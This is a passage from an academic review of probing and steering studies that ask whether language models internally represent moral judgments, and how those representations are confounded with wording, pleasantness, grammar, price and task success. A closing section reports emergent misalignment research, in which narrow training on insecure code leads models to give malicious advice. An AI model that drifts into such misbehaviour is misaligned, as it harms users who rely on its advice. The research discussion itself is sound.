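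The virtue scores also need a different baseline. Only one of the five traits offered for each scenario fits, so a probe that always answered no would score 80%, which makes 95% less impressive. Xu and colleagues don't report this baseline. If they kept the original one-in-five proportion, even the 67% transfer from deontology could be due to chance, because a probe that answered yes to a random 22% of the virtue items would score 0.22 × 0.2 + 0.78 × 0.8 ≈ 0.67.

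They also looked for signs of conflict inside the models. If *p*ᵈ and *p*ᵘ are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes give for the same scenario, the conflict score is

*C* = |*p*ᵈ − *p*ᵘ| × min(*c*ᵈ, *c*ᵘ), where *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|

so it is high only when the probes disagree and both are confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers per scenario and found that models were less consistent where conflict was higher, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. They acknowledge that difficult scenarios might cause both. It is also unclear that such disagreement is a conflict between duty and welfare, since one probe learned to judge excuses and the other to say which of two scenarios was more pleasant.

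After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two checks that count against their probes. They rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning and found that the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated poorly, though they give no figure. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose A over B but did not make their ethical answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes partly reflect how the benchmark's creators built each task.

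The rephrasing result is more damaging than the failure to steer the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark found that, for truth, logistic regression can yield a direction that classifies well but steers badly, so a direction extracted by a different method might have steered the answers. But a direction is not tracking the act if its reading changes a good deal when someone describes the same act in other words.

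### Rules, consequences and the wording of the question

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tried to separate a question's framing from its correct verdict. Each question either cited a rule ("Given the social rule that …") or pointed to consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved …"), then asked whether the action was acceptable. Within each framing, the correct verdict was permissive in half the cases and prohibitive in the other half. The scenarios came from ETHICS and two similar collections, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101.

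Shi trained one logistic-regression probe to distinguish the framings and another to distinguish the verdicts, in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.899 with framing and 0.025 with verdict. For the verdict direction, the correlations were 0.856 with verdict and 0.022 with framing. The other two models gave similar results, and in all three the two sets of positions were almost uncorrelated.

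So probes can detect framing and verdict separately in the activations. The near-independence of their scores is less surprising given that Shi balanced the labels so that framing did not predict verdict. Two accurate probes trained on unrelated labels will tend to give unrelated scores.

Both probes got every benchmark test item right. Shi then wrote 32 new items with different phrasing and compared the framing probe with three classifiers that used only the words.

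| Classifier for framing | Benchmark items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Trained on single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Trained on word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |

Shi cites the probe's lead of 0.156 in accuracy over the word-pair classifier as evidence that it captures more than the templates' wording. Its lead over the single-word classifier is 0.094, or three items out of 32. The keyword list got 24 items right, and the probe got 19. Tossing a coin would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time.

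This drop concerns the framing direction, which separates two ways of asking a moral question. The verdict direction is much closer to a moral direction, but Shi reports neither a result for it on the new items nor a word-based baseline. So the experiment doesn't show whether the verdict direction still works when the wording changes.

However, the verdict probe may be detecting only wording. It matched all of the labels using Qwen's activations, whereas Qwen's own answers matched only 61.3%. Perhaps the activations carry moral information that the model fails to use. But the wording of the questions may also reveal the verdict. One question is whether being careful around unfamiliar animals is acceptable, given the rule that you should be careful around unfamiliar animals.

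### Do steering and transfer answer the objection?

Shi's main argument that the framing direction reflects more than wording is that steering with it changes the model's answers. Steering with the framing direction shifted the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers by 1.715 on average, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for two random directions of the same strength.

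This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's later processing, but not that it carries moral content, because wording affects verdicts too. When Shi rewrote consequence questions as rule questions, the answers shifted by about as much as they did under steering. A direction that represents only the phrase "given the rule that" could therefore have the same effect. Ablating the directions had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model also carries the same information in other ways.

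Shi also steered the model on ten pairs of new questions in which the two framings call for opposite verdicts. In one, a doctor has one dose of a drug and must choose between a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a ten-year-old child. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven and changed none of the answers to the consequence questions. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed both kinds of answer. But such a push would change only answers that were already borderline, and Shi suggests that the model was confident about the consequence questions.

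Steering the model by adding the verdict direction made it more favourable to permissible acts in rule questions, by 1.113, but less favourable to them in consequence questions, by 0.410. If the direction simply represented the model's verdict, both effects should have had the same sign.

Shi's other reply is that the framing probe transfers between collections. When tested on each collection after training on the others, it scored 1.000 on Social Chemistry, 1.000 on ETHICS commonsense and 0.900 on Moral Stories, but only 0.517, about chance, on ETHICS deontology. The three high scores show that the probe had not merely memorised scenarios, but it may still depend on the question's wording, because Shi used similar question templates for those three collections. In the deontology items, both framings begin "Given that", followed by an excuse. We would expect this pattern of scores from a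 probe that detects opening phrases.

### Moral differences without loaded words

The best evidence on the other side comes from *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which examines base models in the OLMo family at many points during training. The paper uses 200 pairs of sentences that have the same main verb and differ by only a word or two, excluding strong words such as "murder" and "torture". In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one.

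A classifier trained on single words got 63% of these right. To see whether a probe could do more than recognise particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types of pair, such as those that differ in motive, and tested it on a fourth type that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probe transferred to the fourth type. This ability also appeared later in training, at around step 5,000, than the ability to separate sentences by a single loaded word, which appeared at around step 1,000.

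This is hard to explain if probes recognise only the words they were trained on. But it does not show that the model combines the words into a judgment of the act, because the words themselves are similarly unpleasant ("humiliate" and "hurt") or pleasant ("protect" and "safe"). A model could represent that similarity word by word, and a probe could use it without detecting who did what to whom. The single-word classifier is too weak a baseline to rule this out, since it ignores words it was not trained on. Averaged word vectors, like those that Hendrycks and colleagues used, would be a fairer comparison.

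Tests of what models write also suggest that explicit moral cues help them pick out what matters morally. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had people compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by members of the public. On scenarios from published research, four models were significantly better than the public at picking out what mattered morally, and none was worse. On new scenarios, which avoided morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among other details, three were significantly worse and none was better. The new scenarios differed from the published ones in several ways, so loaded language may not fully explain the result. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now old.

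### What a good test set would need

The cleanest test would use pairs of sentences with exactly the same words but different moral verdicts. For example, "The nurse lied to the thief to protect the patient" describes a defensible lie, while "The nurse lied to the patient to protect the thief" describes a bad one. Any classifier that ignores word order, including one that averages word vectors, gives both sentences the same verdict and so scores exactly 50% on such pairs. A probe that scored much higher would have to be using the relations between the people.

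The set would also need examples that describe the same act in very different words. A probe should give a killing much the same score whether the text calls it butchery or "dealing with the problem", provided the context makes clear what happened. Xu and colleagues' probes failed this check. Reblitz-Richardson describes a version of it, along with tests that hold out particular words or swap them to mislead the probe, but did not run any of them.

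The question and the meaning of the label should stay the same throughout, and the two answers should be equally common, so that a failure to transfer can't be due to a change of task. Different people should write the training and test items, because a probe could learn to predict the labels from one writer's habits. The test should also be much larger than Shi's. Researchers would need about 220 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probe with a true accuracy of 59.4% from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level.

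## Does a model have one moral axis or several?

A model that represents moral content could give each act a single position between good and bad, or it could represent separately that the act breaks a promise, relieves pain and disobeys an order.

The difference matters for moral seemings because of a view W. D. Ross defended in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross thought that several kinds of consideration count for or against an act, such as whether it keeps a promise, repays a kindness, helps someone or injures someone. He called these prima facie duties, but philosophers now usually call them *pro tanto* duties, meaning that each has some weight but others can outweigh it. Suppose a woman who has promised to meet a friend passes a road accident on the way. Her promise counts in favour of driving on, and the victims' need counts in favour of stopping. Ross held that claims of this kind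 are self-evident to a mature person who thinks about them, much as mathematical axioms are. But what she should do overall is not self-evident, since it depends on everything about her situation, and Ross thought people could have only probable opinions about it.

If Ross is right, moral knowledge starts from seemings about single considerations, and one good-bad axis would be a poor counterpart for them. Suppose stopping scores +3 for the help it gives and −1 for the broken promise. On a single axis it scores +2, the same as a modest favour that breaks no promise. That score doesn't show the broken promise, which for Ross still counts against stopping even when stopping is right. A single axis would fit some other accounts better. In Huemer's organ case, killing the visitor seems wrong, and that seeming is a verdict on a whole act.

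### Six foundations

Researchers looking for several moral directions have mostly taken their categories from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, holds that human moral judgment draws on about six innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. It is a theory of what people moralise about, not of whether they are right to. It also predicts two groups of concerns, with care, fairness and liberty protecting individuals and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding people together.

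In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per moral foundation in three base models from the OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but the sentences were easy to tell apart. In Reblitz-Richardson's companion study of OLMo's training, a classifier using only single words got 86% of them right.

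The angles between the six directions are more informative. An average cosine near 1 would mean that the model has one direction for moral content of every kind, and an average near 0 would mean six unrelated directions. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the average was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. One can picture this by writing each direction as

*v*ᵢ = √*c* · *u* + √(1 − *c*) · *w*ᵢ

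where *u* is a part common to all six and *w*ᵢ is a part peculiar to foundation *i*, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two of the directions is then exactly *c*. So on this picture about a quarter of each direction, measured by squared length, is common to all six, and the rest is its own.

Some of this overlap might have come from the method. To check, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. When non-moral examples were compared with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. The method can therefore create overlap by itself, but giving each sentence its own matching neutral sentence largely prevents this.

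It is less clear that the common part is moral. Tense and topic are largely unrelated, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Directions for six kinds of illness might overlap just as much. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the common part could be emotional charge, which most moral sentences carry, but did not test this by comparing them with emotional, non-moral sentences.

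The predicted grouping did not appear, but the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10. In the smallest model, the theory's division never ranked above fourth of the ten (*p* ≥ 0.40). These results are weak evidence against a strong grouping and little evidence for or against a slight one.

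Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But at all three layers for which the study gives a full set of cosines, care and sanctity overlap less than the average pair. They may cluster together mainly because neither groups with loyalty, authority and liberty, which overlap most with each other at the middle and final layers. Liberty and authority often conflict as moral values, so their overlap may simply reflect a common topic, people with power over others.

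These probes compare moral sentences with neutral ones, so they measure moral relevance rather than valence, and a common topic is enough for a probe to find a direction. The authority probe's training doesn't require it to distinguish justified obedience from wrongful defiance. Ross's duties, by contrast, count *for* or *against* an act. A model could therefore have six directions for moral topics but only one for good and bad.

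Some evidence suggests that the same small model has a shared good-bad direction. Reblitz-Richardson's other probe, which separated good acts from bad ones described with the same verb, averaged 84.8% on types of sentence pair it was not trained on. But those types differed in whether the motive, the target or the consequence changed, so the result does not show that one direction covers both broken promises and cruelty.

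### Does the model represent moral tension?

For the same study of foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 types to tell its dilemmas from neutral sentences. The next step was to measure how much of each dilemma direction *d* lay in the plane containing the directions for its two foundations:

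*S* = ‖projection of *d* onto the plane‖²

If a dilemma direction were just a mixture of its two foundations, *S* would be 1. At the best layer for each type, *S* averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes of foundations not involved in the dilemma. So the dilemma directions resemble their components, but about 88% of each lies outside the plane. The two foundations contributed about equally to the part inside it.

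Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment", but the evidence supports neither half of this conclusion. If it were right, it would fit Ross's view very well, since the model would represent two considerations without a verdict on which prevails.

The 88% need not represent tension. Reblitz-Richardson elsewhere attributes much of it to style, because the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. Changing the texts can leave an even larger remainder when there is no dilemma. When Reblitz-Richardson extracted the foundation directions again in the 7-billion-parameter model, using 30 published vignettes, each new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the old direction for the same foundation. Squaring these cosines gives an overlap of at most about 4%. With five vignettes per foundation,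 much of that mismatch must be noise, but the dilemma probes are noisy too, since each had only 16 training pairs.

The experiment also could not have revealed a resolved judgment, because each probe compared dilemmas with neutral text, not dilemmas the model would resolve in favour of care with ones it would resolve in favour of authority. Both topics come up in every dilemma of that type, so we would expect them to contribute equally whether or not the model had reached a verdict. A better test of tension would compare cases where care and authority conflict to cases where they agree, such as a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following protocol.

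It is also unclear whether the model uses the six directions. Ablating one of them in the larger model affected continuations about its foundation more than continuations about the others, but Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with ablating random directions. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) mentions earlier work in which suppressing a probe's direction in a model of about a billion parameters failed to capture the model's behaviour, because the model carried the same information in other ways.

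That paper examines OLMoE, a model that sends each piece of text through 8 of the 64 small networks, called experts, in each layer. Reblitz-Richardson trained a moral-against-neutral probe on each of the 1,024 experts, and 1,020 of the probes were more than 75% accurate. Moral relevance was spread across almost the whole network rather than confined to a few specialised experts, though these probes did not distinguish one foundation from another.

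### Different directions with the same effect

Cosines cannot show whether a model uses two directions for different purposes. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this by intervention. It covers 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers found that the moral information the models use lies in a shared *endorsement subspace*, which consists of a few directions and all their mixtures. Each moral system has its own direction in this subspace, but the researchers could intervene with one system's direction in place of another's. How well this worked depended on which system they were targeting.

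A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the subspace has coordinates *x* and *y*, the direction for duties is (1, 0), and the direction for outcomes is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If the later layers compute approval as *x* + *y* on a question about outcomes, a push of a given size along either direction raises approval equally. If they compute it as *x* + 0.5*y* on a question about duties, a push along the outcomes direction still raises approval, but only half as much as the same push along the duties direction.

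So six foundation directions 75 degrees apart could likewise all push a model towards the same verdict. This would be consistent with Ross's view that quite different considerations bear on the single question of what to do. But it would also happen if the directions were just different vocabularies for expressing approval. The moral systems, unlike Ross's duties, are rival theories of what makes acts right. They agree about most ordinary acts, so we should expect some interchangeability.

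The interchangeability may have limits. *Where Paths Split* uses a pair of directions at certain layers to separate utilitarian from deontological reasoning. It makes the smallest change to the activations that brings their positions along both directions to weights the user chooses. This shifts the balance between the two kinds of reasoning in the model's answers to real-life dilemmas. Two directions might therefore have similar effects on whether a model approves of an act but different effects on the reasons it gives.

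Xu and colleagues found that probes transfer unevenly between ethical tasks. That finding is compatible with all this, because it concerns whether a probe for one task can classify examples from another, not what happens when someone pushes the activations along the probe's direction.

### Switching frameworks while reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) looked for several moral frameworks in what models write. They asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason about everyday moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement. The framework with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout only 16% to 18% of the answers.

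This probably overstates how much the reasoning changed. The leading framework at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, where an even split would give 20, so a small shift in the scoring could produce a switch. At the third step, the models were also told to consider multiple perspectives. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, restricting the step-by-step reasoning to one framework lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%, which is better evidence that mixing frameworks matters.

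Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen at the end of each step to predict the division of points. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted division matches the actual one. The best probes had errors of 0.123 in Llama and 0.137 in Qwen. Predicting from the step number alone gave errors of 0.159 and 0.165, so using the activations improved the predictions modestly.

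The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama but 17 of 81 in Qwen. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen may establish the framework early, whereas Llama encodes it after more processing. But the probes failed to train properly at 23 of Qwen's late layers, with errors above 1 from layer 57 onwards, a range that includes Llama's best layer, and as high as 11.77. Huang and colleagues exclude the failed layers from their claims, so the comparison cannot show that Qwen's late layers carry less of this information than Llama's.

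Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure activations recorded after the model had started writing out an argument, which is too late for them to be a counterpart of a moral seeming.

### How far the results fit together

The results are compatible if a model represents several moral topics or styles of reasoning along different directions, which feed into a smaller set of directions that govern approval. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports separate directions for the foundations rather than a single scale of harm. Together, the studies make it unlikely that a model represents everything moral along one direction, but they leave open whether it represents good and bad that way.

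This combined picture is still a conjecture. Reblitz-Richardson studied moral foundations in small base models, while the endorsement study examined moral theories in mostly larger models. Nobody has shown that the foundation directions lie in the endorsement subspace. Neither study isolated a pro tanto duty, which would require comparing, for instance, kept promises with broken ones and help given with help refused.

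Directions from those comparisons would allow a more direct test of Ross's picture. Researchers could start with a sentence about a woman who breaks a promise to meet a friend, then add that she stopped to save an accident victim. The addition should move the model's representation towards good on a single good-bad axis. If the model also represents the promise as a separate consideration, the position along the promise direction should not change, because she still broke her promise.

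## Is the direction moral, or does it measure goodness of every kind?

People call deeds, dinners, sentences and bargains good, and language models learn from text that uses the word in all these ways. A direction extracted by comparing good acts with bad ones could therefore track something much broader than morality. Rescuing a child is morally better than drowning one, but it is also more pleasant to read about and more of a success. If a direction measured a mixture of these qualities, a reading at its bad end might be a counterpart of something seeming bad, but not of it seeming morally wrong.

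### Immoral acts and bad grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from attacking a crowd to donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors ("I donating my kidney save a stranger's life"), so that morality and grammar varied independently across 68 sentences. A second set of 68 described the same acts in correct English but added a background object at one of four price levels. In one version, for example, the kidney donor notices a cheap Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another, a very expensive Patek Philippe.

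Two groups of 67 people rated the first set from −10 to 10, one for morality and the other for grammar. Their average ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people's grammar ratings hardly depended on how moral a sentence's content was. For Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the correlation was 0.46. It gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave the same sentence 8.22. Qwen's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the actual prices.

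| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
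| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Large recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show neither effect, but their size is not the reason. Across all the models, the number of parameters correlated at only 0.03 with the strength of the grammar effect. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shows the effect almost as strongly as the small one, while GPT-OSS 20B hardly shows it. Cho and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to behave alike, and suspect that how developers train them matters more than size.

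The price result is less secure than the grammar result. Cho and colleagues told the models to rate "the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", which a model could easily misread. When they added a definition of economic value as market price, regardless of moral connotations, the effect stayed significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01. The grammar effect survived a similar definition in 6 of 11 models. The price result also lacks a human comparison, because nobody asked people to rate the prices.

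Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and the price effect in 15 of the 19. The confusion therefore occurs mainly in quick answers, which are the better comparison with seemings because seemings also arise without prior reasoning.

### Which way does the influence run?

The models' moral ratings remained accurate throughout. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at about 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. If the model had only one scale of goodness, bad grammar should have lowered its moral ratings, but it did not.

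Cho and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the activations. They defined the moral direction as the difference between the mean activations for 48 virtuous and 48 harmful acts, and extracted directions for grammar and price in the same way. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Positions along the grammar direction depended on both grammar and morality, but positions along the moral direction depended only on morality.

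This is some evidence that the moral direction really is moral, but the asymmetry could also arise if the two directions overlapped and the moral differences were simply larger. Suppose that replacing a bad act with a good one moves the activations by (4, 0), and correcting the grammar moves them by (0.6, 0.8). The unit directions are then (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. The two changes have these effects on the readings:

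| Change to the sentence | Moral reading | Grammar reading |
|---|---|---|
| A good act replaces a bad one | +4 | +2.4 |
| Correct grammar replaces bad grammar | +0.6 | +1 |

Readings on the grammar direction mostly reflect morality, while readings on the moral direction seem almost unaffected by grammar, even though the overlap between the two directions is symmetric. The test sentences may well have differed more in morality than in grammar, since the moral wrongs included mass murder and the grammatical errors were as minor as missing articles. A moral direction could therefore contain a good deal of general goodness and still pass this test.

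The results for price fit poorly with the idea that a single direction measures every kind of goodness. In the three models that Cho and colleagues examined most closely, positions along the moral and price directions correlated positively in the early layers, at 0.25 to 0.37, but strongly negatively in the middle layers, reaching −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B. If both directions measured the same goodness, the correlation should not change sign between layers. However, the correlation also depends on the examples used, because when Cho and colleagues rebuilt the price direction from objects without brand names, the highest correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.95.

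The base versions of all three models also have the overlap, so it does not come only from instruction tuning. But tuning can change it greatly. At one layer of Mistral Small 24B, the correlation between moral and grammar positions differed by 1.07 between the base and tuned versions, so it must have been positive in one and negative in the other. Cho and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the overlap begins with the many uses of "good" in the training text and that later training reinforces it by rewarding good answers of every kind.

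### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether moral information was causing the errors, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted the direction twice:

*h′* = *h* − 2(*h · v*)*v*

This reverses a sentence's position along *v* instead of setting it to zero. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It also made the grammar ratings more accurate and the moral ratings less accurate, but did not affect ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size.

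It is odd that reversing *v* helped. If the price rating were the true price plus an error due to morality, and *v* carried the whole error, reversing *v* would only flip the error's sign. The model would overprice watches at crime scenes instead of underpricing them. But if *v* carried half the moral information and other directions carried the rest, the reversed half would cancel the other half. Ordinary ablation would then leave half the error in place, which would also explain why it did so little. Cho and colleagues mention redundancy as a possible reason but are not certain.

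The experiment shows that moral information interferes with judgments of price and grammar, at least in these models. Later layers therefore use the moral direction when judging the worth of a watch, as they might use a measure of general goodness. The experiment doesn't show that the direction itself measures price or grammar.

### Could it be pleasantness?

Wrong acts are usually unpleasant to read about. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate their original sentences for both morality and pleasantness, the two ratings correlated at 1.00. So the apparent interference from morality could instead come from valence.

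They ran two controls. For the first, they wrote morally neutral sentences that ranged from pleasant (the first warm day after a long winter) to unpleasant (a rotting rat behind the cupboard), and again varied grammar and price. In all 11 models, pleasantness affected grammar ratings less than morality had. The average correlation was 0.18 for pleasantness and 0.37 for morality, and the effect of pleasantness was significant in only one model. For price, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it predicted price ratings better than morality had, at 0.85 against 0.73.

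The grammar result favours a moral explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a dead rat is much less awful than an attack on a crowd. Pleasantness may have had less influence because it varied less.

The second control paired good deeds with bad luck and bad deeds with good luck. In one sentence, a market trader has sold almost nothing all morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid. In another, the trader has sold out by noon and keeps the old man's money. Claude rated the two sentences equally pleasant but gave them 7.0 and 2.8 for morality. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings still predicted grammar ratings at 0.30 and price ratings at 0.46 after Cho and colleagues adjusted for pleasantness. But pleasantness and morality correlated at 0.57 and 0.67 in the two new sets, and the adjustment used Claude's ratings instead of people's. If those ratings measure pleasantness imperfectly,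 some of its effect will remain after the adjustment and be mistaken for an effect of morality.

Both controls also tested the models' ratings rather than the extracted direction. A more direct test would measure where the two market traders fall along the moral direction. They should be far apart if the direction tracks morality and close together if it tracks pleasantness. La Cava and Tagarelli's comparison of a moral direction with a merely favourable one is already some evidence that moral directions contain more than pleasantness.

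### A direction for feeling good

There is good evidence that many models have a direction for pleasantness. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions, such as joy, fear and disgust, and one neutral, with 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged a model's activations for each story and took the first principal component of the nine averages. In Qwen3-4B, a positive film review scored higher on this direction than a negative one 83% of the time, although they had used no reviews or labels for positive and negative to find it.

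They repeated the procedure in 14 models. Readings from Qwen3 models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.995, while the average across model families was 0.585. They found no clear valence direction in three older, smaller models. So "shared" is accurate within one family but somewhat overstates the agreement across families.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) showed that models use this direction. Ablating it lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen's accuracy close to chance. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. But steering with the direction worked only in Llama and Mistral models.

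Any comparison of kind acts with cruel ones is likely to pick up some of the valence direction, but it is unclear how much. Neither study measured the angle between the valence direction and a moral one, or checked whether a model can still tell right from wrong after the valence direction is removed. Even a large overlap would be ambiguous, because the valence direction could itself partly represent morality, since a story that illustrates anger or disgust may well describe someone behaving badly.

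Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) separated emotions more finely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they extracted directions for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters with those emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the findings replicated in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for valence.

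Sofroniew and colleagues then asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while Claude processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

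So directions for emotions can affect whether a model prefers a harmful activity to a harmless one. But the scores measured preference, and some of the 64 activities were disagreeable rather than harmful. A person may avoid both fraud and paperwork but think only fraud is wrong. The experiment therefore does not show that emotion directions affect what the model judges to be wrong.

### A direction for things going well

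Success is another kind of good that a moral direction might pick up. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is working. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player has worked out the requirement, its next paragraph meets the requirement at a particular word or punctuation mark. The direction is the average activation after that point minus the average before it.

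The direction also worked on unrelated tasks. Readings were higher for correct code than for code with errors, and they dropped just before the model abandoned an approach to a mathematics problem. The model became less likely to change its approach when steered towards high value and more likely when steered towards low value.

This direction appears to track the model's own progress rather than the goodness of what it reads about. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". After training, when the preferred word appeared in the model's own answer, it had the highest reading among the options 36.2% of the time, up from 21%. They saw no such increase when the word appeared in the user's message, and steering an option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the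 model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is.

Some moral directions could still pick up such confidence. After instruction tuning, the real user prompts with the lowest readings included politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model did not show this pattern. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore partly measure how well the model's answer is likely to go. This is less of a risk with descriptions of other people's conduct, since the model has no task to succeed or fail at beyond processing them.

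Success and pleasantness may be connected inside models. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes models trained with rewards and punishments in a maze that had no emotional or moral content. The direction for punished behaviour aligned with negative emotion concepts and made words about failure more likely. The evidence suggests that training drew on a representation of doing well or badly that the base model already had. This supports a direction broader than any one kind of good, but because the maze had no moral content, the experiment cannot show that the direction includes moral wrongness.

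### Does bad behaviour spread along a bad direction?

*Emergent misalignment* might also be evidence of a broad direction for badness. When researchers train a model further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it starts to misbehave in other ways, such as giving malicious advice. If insecure code and malicious advice both lie towards the bad end of one direction, training a model to write insecure code could push it towards that end and make it worse at everything else too.

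Cho and colleagues suspect that the narrow training shifts or reverses one or more of the overlapping value directions. They cite earlier studies in which different misaligned behaviours appeared to depend on a common set of directions, but they have not yet tested the connection. They could do so by repeating their grammar test on a model before and after the narrow training. If the training reverses a direction that grammar ratings also depend on, sentences about cruelty should get higher grammar ratings after the training than before.

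Li, Dai and colleagues offer a less dramatic explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found that misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the base model represents as similar to the training examples. The further a prompt was from the centre of those examples, the less evil the response tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general misalignment direction that transferred from one misaligned model to another.

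This counts against the simplest version of the conjecture, in which one bad direction spreads misbehaviour everywhere. It is still possible that training shifts several value directions by different amounts, depending on the examples, but this explains the spread no better than similarity does. Emergent misalignment is therefore currently weak evidence that moral directions measure badness in general.

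### The sentimentalist's reply

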